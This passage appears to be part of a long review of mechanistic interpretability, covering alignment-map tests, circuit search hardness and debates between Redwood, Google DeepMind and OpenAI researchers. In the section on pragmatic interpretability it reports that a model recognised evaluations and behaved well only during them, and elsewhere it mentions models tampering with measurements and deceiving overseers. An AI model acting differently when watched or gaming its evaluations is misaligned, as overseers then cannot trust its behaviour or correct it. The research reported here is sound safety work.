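Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested agents on AI research more broadly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They could hardly have relied on memorised answers, since the papers were unpublished. Two papers are too few to say much about interpretability in particular, but the result suggests that better coding alone won't enable HyVE to do research independently.

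*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is more encouraging. Its agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, without much loss of general ability. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve the results.

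These agents could use public benchmarks to check whether a method worked, and they changed the models' behaviour without having to explain it. Their success shows what agents can do when they have a good score to optimise. Agents that explain networks would need an equally good score for explanations.

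## Whether a formal test can pick out the right explanation

The obvious scores for an agent or search algorithm to optimise are loss recovered, from causal scrubbing, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Fully automating the research with either score means assuming that a high-scoring explanation is the right one, or near enough for its purpose.

The premise matters less when a person tests a single idea, because the person usually has other reasons to believe it. Suppose half of the ideas researchers test are right, every right idea passes, and 1% of false ideas pass too. Then about 99% of the ideas that pass are right. Now suppose a program runs the same test on 10,000 hypotheses, only one of which is right. About 100 false ones pass as well, so a hypothesis that passes has about a 1% chance of being right. More data doesn't help if the false hypotheses really do score well, as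 some did under causal scrubbing when their errors cancelled. A program that keeps adjusting its hypothesis to raise the score is even less reliable, because it can raise the score by exploiting any weakness in the test.

### An alignment map that does the work

If an alignment map is complicated enough, it can carry out the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, instead of just translating the network's activations.

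Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and must output p. One neuron holds p, another holds q, and the network outputs the value of the first. According to a false hypothesis, the network computes v = p XOR q and then outputs v XOR q. The hypothesis gives the right answer on every input because the second XOR undoes the first. But the network never computes an XOR, and if an experimenter treats either neuron as v, IIA is 50%, no better than guessing.

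Now suppose the alignment map may be any reversible function of the two neurons, such as

φ(p, q) = (p XOR q, q)

The experimenter can then swap v as follows.

1. The network runs on p = 1 and q = 0. The map translates the neurons' values into v = 1 and q = 0.
2. On another input, p = 1 and q = 1, so v = 0. The experimenter replaces the first run's v with this 0 and leaves q alone.
3. The map now runs in reverse to turn v = 0 and q = 0 back into neuron values. It calculates p = 0 XOR 0 = 0 and puts a 0 in the first neuron.
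4. The network outputs 0, as the hypothesis predicts for v = 0 and q = 0.

Both inputs have p = 1, so copying the first neuron from one run to the other could not have produced the 0, which came from the map. The same trick works for all 16 pairs of inputs, so the false hypothesis gets an IIA of 100%.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map nearly always exists. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every hypothesis graph that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The proof makes five assumptions:

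- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the hypothesis, with a neuron for each node in the right order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
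- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns the method the network uses. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random parameters, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail for some language models in theory, though it rarely seems to in practice.

The proof generalises the XOR trick. Because the activations still identify the input, the map can compute the value of each node in the hypothesis graph, store it in one coordinate and keep everything else in the spare ones. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. Since this combination is otherwise unconstrained, the map can convert it into activations that make the network give the predicted answer.

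Such a map may amount to an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find one of these maps by training on a limited number of examples.

### What trained maps can do

To test whether training finds such maps, they modified distributed alignment search to learn a reversible neural network instead of the usual rotation. They first used the task in which the answer is "true" if two pairs of items both match or both differ. With a rotation, the variables for the matching pairs became much harder to find in the third layer of a small MLP. With the more powerful reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. For one hypothesis, that the network keeps a copy of the first item, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments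 suggested that the maps were not powerful enough for this hypothesis.

They then tried an MLP with random parameters, before any training. IIA reached more than 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme result in language models. They used the task about John and Mary and a hypothesis with one yes-or-no variable, which records which of the two names the sentence repeats. They tested transformers from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters, and IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the maps could still align them with the hypothesis after training, though less accurately.

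The 410-million-parameter model started to do the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most powerful map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, and even before the first step. IIA with a rotation roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end.

Another experiment comes closer to what an automatic search would face, because it compares two sensible hypotheses about a network whose method is known. Let a, b and c record whether each of three pairs of items matches. The formulas

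(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

always agree, but they have different intermediate steps. Using interchange intervention training, the researchers trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second, then tested both hypotheses on each. The table gives approximate IIA in the second layer, where they had trained the intermediate values to appear.

| Trained method | Hypothesis | Single neurons or a rotation | Reversible neural network |
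|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | First formula | 100% | nearly 100% |
| First formula | Second formula | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Second formula | Second formula | 100% | 100% |
| Second formula | First formula | 65% | 100% |

With simple maps, the search would pick the right formula both times. With powerful ones it would have almost nothing to go on.

### Many explanations of one small network

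Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained MLPs with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates such as XOR, with one output per gate, and varied the number of gates and the size of the hidden layers.

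They counted explanations in the two orders researchers usually follow. In the first, they started from the network and counted the circuits that reproduce a gate perfectly, then the valid interpretations of each circuit. In the second, they started from the algorithm and counted the algorithms that align perfectly with the network, then the smallest sets of neurons where each one fits. Neither order led to a single answer. Several algorithms could fit the same network, and each could sometimes fit in more than one part of it.

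The counts Méloux and colleagues report are lower bounds. To keep the search manageable, they considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components, and they counted interpretations only for those circuits.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the different interpretations describe the same mechanism in different words. Suppose a network computes the XOR of two bits with two hidden neurons. The first is 1 if at least one bit is 1, the second is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 if the first neuron is 1 and the second is 0. We can read the first neuron as "at least one bit is 1", with 1 meaning true, or as "neither bit is 1", with 0 meaning true. The second neuron also has two readings, so there are four interpretations. All four pass every swap as long as the rule for the output changes to match.

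Two different circuits that each reproduce the behaviour are a more serious problem, because a search that stops at the first perfect score will miss the other circuit.

### Allowing only simple maps

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only rotations, as distributed alignment search originally did. This assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store each variable in its own set of directions in activation space. A stricter version allows only individual neurons and assumes that each variable has its own neurons.

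The restriction would have worked well in the experiments above. No rotation gives the false XOR hypothesis a perfect score, and rotations were enough to distinguish the two formulas. But the researchers had trained those two networks to store the intermediate values directly in neurons, so simple maps were certain to work. An ordinary network might not store its intermediate values in a form that simple maps can recover.

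Sutter and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Language models appear to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so this need not be a problem for a test that allows only rotations. But other studies have found that language models encode some grammatical structure non-linearly, and that an older type of network encodes some sequences non-linearly. If a network stores a variable this way, the test can reject a true hypothesis.

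This may have happened when they trained a network on the a, b and c task without telling it which formula to use. In the last two layers, the first formula's IIA with simple maps rose early in training and then fell, while its IIA with powerful maps stayed near 100%. The network may have switched to a more complicated encoding of the same variables, or it may have stopped using the formula. The high IIA with powerful maps doesn't show which happened, because such maps also reach high IIA on untrained networks.

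On the John and Mary task, IIA with a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for that task because linear IIA closely followed the model's performance, but they admit that they can't formalize this intuition.

### Testing on new inputs

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs it wasn't trained on. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the untrained model with the hypothesis. The fully trained model still had perfect IIA with a powerful map and fairly high IIA with a rotation.

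This reply assumes that a network encodes a variable by the same rule across inputs, and that a map with an equally general rule can't make the network appear to encode a variable it doesn't. Changing the names can expose maps that depend on particular examples. But that test separated a trained network from an untrained one, which is easier than choosing between two hypotheses about a trained network.

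The a, b and c experiment is less encouraging for that choice. Its items were lists of random numbers, so the test inputs were also new, and the wrong formula still reached nearly 100%. The XOR map would pass too, because it is a short rule and, if the two bits were part of a longer input, would work just as well on new inputs.

Testing on new inputs can also lead researchers to reject a correct explanation. A network that has memorised separate facts about individual people may have no common rule for storing them, so a map that is correct for some names may not work for others.

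### Preferring the shortest explanation

One could also add the lengths of the hypothesis graph and the alignment map, and choose the explanation with the smallest total. The hypothesis "the network copies p" needs one step and no translation, so its total is much smaller than the XOR hypothesis's.

Someone then has to decide how much extra length an additional point of IIA is worth. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable rather than read it. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and training probes to have short descriptions, but they never agreed on a solution.

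Preferring short explanations also assumes that training tends to produce methods that are short in the language used to describe them. The network that learned modular addition used Fourier transforms, but most people would write down a shorter procedure. A search that put too much weight on length would select that shorter procedure instead of the one the network uses.

### Accepting several explanations

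If several explanations serve a purpose equally well, it may not matter which one the search returns. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs of the two-bit network can use the XOR hypothesis, since it gives the right answer on every input. The same hypothesis would be a poor guide for editing the network, because the network contains no XOR computation to remove.

This reply assumes that someone can check usefulness separately from the score. In the vault example, two explanations passed on the trusted days, but only the one that left out the picture detector exposed the thief.

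It would help to know when two explanations are really different. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the four readings of the XOR circuit should count as one.

Their algorithm, Congruity, compares two networks without anyone having to state what either does. It changes parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still use the same method. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. The score is

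1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the variant from the same network was at least as close. With 100 rounds, s is about 100 if the two networks are indistinguishable, for a score of 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s is 200 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each, with different designs and weights. Pairs of networks that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01, so the score also gave some idea of how different two methods were.

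They then applied it to the John and Mary task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and scores between them averaged 0.13. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small Pythia model and apply that explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters. But the two families also differ in design and training data, which could account for some of the gap. The test with hand-written methods is better evidence because designs varied within each method.

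Congruity can be measured only after someone has identified which parts of a network don't matter, and it doesn't provide an explanation. It also measures similarity with linear functions, so two networks that use the same method could be classed as different if their encodings of the method's variables are non-linearly related.

### Many hypotheses, one dataset

So far, the false hypotheses have had scores that were really high. A search can also find hypotheses that score well by luck.

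Suppose a program tests 1,000 false hypotheses on the same 100 swaps, and each hypothesis has a true interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 80%. Each has a 0.57% chance of passing at least 90 swaps. If the hypotheses' errors are unrelated, about six of the 1,000 will pass that many, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The program can therefore almost always report a false explanation with a measured IIA of 90% or more. On 100 new swaps, that explanation's expected score would be 80%.

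Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a set of statistical methods for this kind of evaluation. The first step is to state exactly what the score is an average of, which means specifying both the inputs and how often the experimenter makes each swap. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the number needed is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk that the true score lies outside it. For a margin of five percentage points and a risk of 5%, this gives 738 swaps.

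Checking the results after every 100 swaps and stopping when they look good makes a lucky result more likely, and the formula doesn't account for this. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, margins that hold at every point of the experiment simultaneously. The simplest version divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 swaps its margin is about 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for a test of fixed length. A more refined version accounts for how much the results vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

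Experimenters also tend to test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail. This finds errors faster but lowers the average score, so the method gives those swaps less weight. For instance, if 10% of swaps should involve node A but the experimenter raises their share to 55%, each counts for 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18 of a swap. The other swaps' share drops from 90% to 45%, so each counts twice. The weighted average still estimates the score the experimenter set out to measure.

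Asiaee treats choosing among many candidates as a separate problem that needs its own correction. The standard correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For 10,000 hypotheses, the formula requires 2,580 swaps per hypothesis instead of 738, a modest increase. This correction works only for a list of candidates drawn up in advance. If a program invents new hypotheses after seeing the results, the simplest safeguard is to test its final choice on swaps it has never used.

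When Asiaee applied these methods to circuits in GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between competing methods had no statistical support. The methods Asiaee applied can certify that a score is high, but not that the explanation is true. For example, they would correctly certify the 100% IIA of the untrained Pythia models.

### Behaviour on which inputs?

Asiaee's first step, specifying the swaps, can determine the result. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong only when two particular variables change together, and each test swaps each variable independently with probability r. For the same network, hypothesis and inputs, IIA is 99% when r = 0.1, because both variables change in 1% of tests, and 75% when r = 0.5, because both change in 25% of tests.

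Explaining a network's behaviour on a dataset could mean accounting for what it does on those inputs, or predicting what it would do if its parts were in combinations of states that those inputs never produce. Most of the tests in this literature use such combinations, although the behaviour being explained never includes them.

A stricter test makes it harder to find any explanation that passes, and the explanation may have to include more of the network. The hope is that such an explanation will still hold on unfamiliar inputs, but Jenner considers the benefits of each kind of strictness very poorly understood. He finds it far from obvious that any one of the existing tests is the right choice for someone who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs rather than edit the network.

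In mechanistic anomaly detection, a test that is too strict can cause anomalies to be missed. In the vault example, the picture detector was always "no" on the trusted days. A stricter test that also sets it to "yes" rejects the explanation that leaves it out, because the prediction changes. The search would then have to include the picture detector in the explanation, and the program would miss the thief. Both explanations account for the predictions on the trusted days, so the data from those days can't determine which one is right.

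## Whether faithful explanations exist and can be found at an acceptable cost

A test that accepted only correct explanations would be of little use if there were none to find. Full automation therefore requires that large networks have explanations much simpler than themselves, and that a computer can find them with an acceptable amount of computation. Christiano roughly expects the first condition to hold but not the second.

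### Irreducible complexity

The first assumption fails if, as Redwood Research feared, most of what powerful AI systems do internally is "in some sense irreducibly complex".

A counting argument shows how a network could lack a short faithful explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^1,000,000 possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2^999,980 descriptions shorter than 999,980 bits. So fewer than one list in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list. An explanation that predicts every answer must therefore almost always be about as long as the list.

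If a network has memorised a million answers, its method may still be easy to state, since it matches each question to a stored answer. That description would explain how retrieval works but would not reveal whether any of the answers is dangerous. Language models have certainly memorised many separate facts, but it is much less clear how far their ability to write code or make plans also consists of unrelated details.

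### Why Redwood gave up

Redwood became more pessimistic because of its results. Shlegeris was still undecided when he first admitted that he didn't know how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but the scores he had seen were much lower. He thought explanations with such scores might be good enough for safety work or might be too incomplete to be useful. He proposed to find out by searching for explanations with high scores and checking whether they helped with another task, such as constructing inputs that make a model fail.

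In a January 2024 review of causal scrubbing, he wrote that its core contribution was a set of negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad it had, and wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he considered producing one infeasible, so measures of faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He wanted researchers who use a model's internals to show that their techniques improve performance on a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

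He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He suspected that few people used it because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad.

In reply, one researcher described applying a home-made version of causal scrubbing to published accounts of small networks that do modular arithmetic, which held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. But these were all toy or tiny models, which Shlegeris had excluded from his claim. The first researcher also agreed that the method keeps showing explanations to be unfaithful or incomplete.

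### How much must an explanation cover?

Shlegeris had argued the point a month earlier in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue with his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt and with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Greenblatt thought that an explanation of a large language model may have to recover about 99% of the model's performance.

The reason is that much weaker models can already do most of what a strong one does. Suppose a baseline that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 7.0, a weaker model has 2.1 and a stronger one has 2.0. Replacing the stronger model with the weaker one then recovers

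(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

of its performance. An explanation with the same score could omit everything that only the stronger model can do, including any new and dangerous ability. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size.

Existing explanations fell far short of being faithful. Nanda's best example was a "copy suppression" attention head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes the word less likely. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's contribution on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30–40%. For induction heads, the Redwood side guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover 10–20%.

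Nanda doubted that the bar had to be so high. He thought the stronger model mostly differs by getting a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, so researchers could concentrate on those. He also thought that part of the missing performance might come from the ablations. If one head normally cancels part of another's output, replacing one of them disrupts the cancellation. The Redwood side saw no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation could be wrong. Nanda conceded that he would be notably less optimistic if 99% were necessary.

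The sceptics suggested an experiment in which researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, extract an explanation from the large model and add it to the small one. The explanation would succeed if it closed 80% of the performance gap. This test avoids the problem with the overall percentage because it counts only improvement over the small model. The sceptics expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda wasn't very hopeful either.

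In the comments on the dialogue, one commenter argued that researchers should keep studying whatever an explanation misses until they have explained 99%. Another replied that, with existing methods, researchers reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model, and guessed that models really are that messy. The first commenter blamed primitive methods. If a better method found much smaller circuits, that would be evidence against the second commenter's guess, but failed searches can't settle the disagreement because they are likely under either view.

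### Evidence from trained networks

The circuit hypothesis is the idea that networks carry out their abilities through small circuits. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for it and applied them to six published circuits. They tested whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has no unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had built into a network met these standards, so the tests can evidently recognise an ideal circuit. Circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the standards to varying degrees.

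Discovered circuits can also change with the wording of the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which attribution patching with integrated gradients gave markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts for a behaviour. If the model used one small circuit for all the paraphrases, the wording should hardly matter. But the algorithm may be at fault, since a search that picks up accidental details of its prompts would also give different circuits.

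There is better evidence that training creates some structure. One commenter on the dialogue described an experiment with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and on a copy with random parameters. In the random copy, most features showed no pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to a single token, such as "man". Another commenter reported that two autoencoders trained separately on the same model found nearly the same features, with an average similarity above 0.95. The similarity between features from a trained model and a randomised one was below 0.3.

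Features that make sense to people may not be the ones the network uses. Another commenter imagined a network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers convert a request for a giraffe into fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the remaining layers draw the animal from these quantities alone. An autoencoder trained on the later layers might find separate features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because the data contain those animals. But given the right fifty values, the network would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one. A list of animal features would be longer than the correct explanation and would not predict the unicorn.

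### Training networks to have simpler circuits

OpenAI has tried to make networks easier to explain by changing how it trains them. In the *weight-sparse transformers* it presented in November 2025, most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Leo Gao reports in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the numbers an attention head works with) can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as completing the sentence about John and Mary. The GPT-2 Small circuit for that sentence has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't explain the MLPs.

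Gao acknowledges that this comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to be interpretable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. He guesses that the technique could extend to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model's internal states to those of an ordinary model on a narrow range of inputs. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

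Gao's group tested a circuit by replacing every value outside it with that value's average over the entire training text. This is stricter than using averages from the task's own examples, but he considers it weaker than full causal scrubbing. Redwood's objection that the rest of the network may never have received an average value still applies.

OpenAI found that making a model sparser, by setting more of its weights to zero, also makes it less capable, although the trade-off is less severe for larger models. OpenAI had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and frontier models are vastly larger. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, there is no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

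### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda had become more pessimistic by 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. He saw no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition led companies to deploy systems that matched or exceeded human abilities. On 1 December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks.

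The team's main example of what to do instead came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They didn't need to know how the model recognised tests. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

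Google DeepMind names several obstacles to a complete explanation. Networks store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping patterns (superposition), and some patterns are spread across layers. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features, but they reproduce the activations with an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When an experimenter ablates one component, others often compensate, so the result is misleading about what the component did. Recent models also reason in long chains and use external tools, which makes their overall algorithm much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

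The team wants interpretability researchers to measure their progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks on current models that resemble a problem expected in future ones. It would judge ambitious projects the same way. The team recognises that proxy tasks also have a weakness. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters.

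Gao published his defence of ambitious interpretability four days later. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue, and ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, which can show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

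Gao accepts that existing explanations are poor. Every current technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao concludes that there is plenty of measurable progress left to make, though Shlegeris might see the same result as a reason to stop. Gao hopes that the work on sparse models will lead to an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

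In a critical reply, one commenter asked what full understanding would mean. They argued that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of that detail, and that no person could hold all of it. Perhaps a person could answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that might change it. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, the commenter didn't see why it should be called ambitious. They still wanted most of this research to continue.

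Another commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is a reason to fund some research without a clear application, but it isn't evidence that this research will succeed. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out success and Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, so they disagree mostly about how researchers should spend their time.

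Work from 2026 gives some support to each side. The Anthropic Fellows Program's agents improved models' behaviour by optimising benchmarks, without explaining the models, much as the pragmatic view would predict. Circuit research is also becoming more rigorous, as Gao wants. *Certified Circuits* seeks guarantees that a circuit won't change when the dataset does, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents search algorithms with provable guarantees about the circuits they return.

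### How hard is the search?

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about a trillion years. Search algorithms avoid this by testing only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, but they may miss the best circuit.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether any algorithm for finding circuits could be both fast and reliable. They studied MLPs and many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same answer as the whole on one input, or on all inputs. Many versions are intractable, typically because they are at least *NP-hard*. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also provide a fast way to solve a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling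 and route planning. Researchers have found no fast general method for these despite decades of work.

A made-up network shows where the difficulty comes from. A museum has six corridors and five guards:

| Guard | Corridors watched |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

The first layer has a neuron for each guard, and all five output 1. The second has a neuron for each corridor, which outputs 1 if the neuron of at least one guard who watches that corridor does. The network outputs 1 if all six corridor neurons do. If ablation sets a neuron to zero, the smallest circuit that preserves the output has to contain the smallest team that watches every corridor, which here is A and B. Finding the smallest team for any set of guards and corridors is an NP-hard problem called set cover. An algorithm that quickly found the smallest circuit in every network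 would therefore solve set cover quickly too.

An algorithm that removes one neuron at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can miss the smallest circuit even in this example. If it removes A first, the output stays at 1 because C, D and E cover A's corridors. It can then remove B for the same reason. It can't remove any of the remaining guards, so it returns three guards instead of two. This circuit is minimal in a weak sense, because every part is necessary, but a smaller one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes several kinds of minimal circuit, from weak to strong.

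Accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't generally solve the problem. For many versions of it, Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, within a fixed ratio of it, or even a correct result with high probability. Limiting features such as the size of the circuit often doesn't help. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had similarly found that understanding cognition through its circuits would remain computationally hard, even to approximate, if many of the other obstacles researchers face were removed.

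Some less ambitious problems are easy, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so removing neurons one at a time in a fixed order must break the circuit at some point. Binary search can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. But the circuit it returns may be far larger than necessary.

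These theorems concern worst-case networks, and training may rarely produce networks like them. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in general, even for very small networks, yet gradient descent regularly finds good ones. Good explanations could likewise be possible to find in practice, as Jenner expected.

The results rule out a fast algorithm with guarantees for every network, unless a basic assumption of computer science is wrong. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that researchers rely on approximations because exact search is intractable. Attribution patching, one such approximation, needs only a few passes through a model, so the amount of computation isn't the immediate problem. But nobody knows how much smaller or more faithful the best circuit would be than the ones these approximations find.

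Once a circuit is found, it also has to be interpreted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that the number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with the circuit's size. If each of 26 heads had just two plausible descriptions, there would be about 67 million combinations. Language-model agents avoid most of this search by generating good guesses, which works best when the mechanism is predictable.

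### Explanations that shorten proofs

The length of a computer proof that a network performs well is another measure of how well people understand the network. Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They wanted short proofs of a lower bound on accuracy, with the bound as close as possible to the true accuracy.

Suppose a network's input is four integers from 0 to 63. The simplest proof of its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes infeasible for longer inputs.

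Suppose researchers have worked out that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it. A shorter proof can then check that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, and that the three smaller numbers don't interfere too much. Checking every combination of the smaller numbers would make the proof long again, so it assumes the worst combination. It may then fail to certify many inputs that the network gets right. If it certifies only 15 million inputs, it proves an accuracy of at least 89%, even if the true accuracy is 100%.

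Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and they usually certified a lower accuracy. A more faithful understanding allowed tighter bounds. This method also avoids the cancelling errors that causal scrubbing failed to detect. If researchers are wrong about the mechanism, the proof will be longer or its bound looser, but it can't certify an accuracy the network doesn't have.

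The main obstacle was noise without any apparent structure. A network's weights follow the pattern that the explanation describes only approximately, and the proof has to account for the deviations. Suppose 10,000 deviations of size 0.01 affect a result. In the worst case they all push in the same direction and add up to 100. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically about

√10,000 · 0.01 = 1

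Examining each deviation individually makes the proof long, but allowing for a total of 100 can make the bound useless. The errors also compound from one step of the network to the next. In a heuristic argument, one could assume the deviations are independent and use the smaller estimate.

This noise is a small example of irreducible complexity, since the only complete description of it may be a list of its values. It did little harm to the networks' accuracy, which suggests that an explanation can often omit it in practice, although a proof has to account for it.

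### What different uses require

People and programs need explanations with different properties, and they can afford different searches.

| Use | What the explanation must be like | What the search must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks for the cause of a fault | readable, but possibly incomplete | find one useful lead |
| A person wants to rule out hidden bad behaviour | readable and nearly complete | cover the whole model |
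| A program flags unfamiliar mechanisms | small enough to omit mechanisms that the trusted data don't require | explain the trusted data, then check each new input quickly |
| A program estimates the risk of rare failures | at most about as long as the network | take about as long as training |

Irreducible complexity damages the second use most. The sceptical side of the 2023 dialogue doubted that interpretability could ever provide strong evidence that a model isn't deceptive. Even a complete explanation might be a huge program whose variables all make sense but whose parts combine in ways nobody foresees. Showing that a model is deceptive could be much easier, because a single input that leads it to attempt a takeover would be enough. A partial explanation might help someone find that input, though it would have to compete with simpler methods.

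Shlegeris's pessimism applies less clearly to explanations used by programs. A commenter asked him whether a circuit without labels could still be useful for a practical task. Another commenter replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations people can fully understand and had no strong opinion about unlabelled ones. A program can use an explanation millions of lines long, but the explanation still needs the right structure, as in the vault example.

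For ARC, the harder requirement is finding explanations with an acceptable amount of computation. Its conjecture covers every network design, so ARC can't dismiss difficult networks as unusual. Its plan to build the explanation during training might avoid the search, just as someone who watches a puzzle being made may learn the solution without searching for it. The hardness results for finished networks don't rule this out, but they also don't show that training reveals enough to build the explanation.
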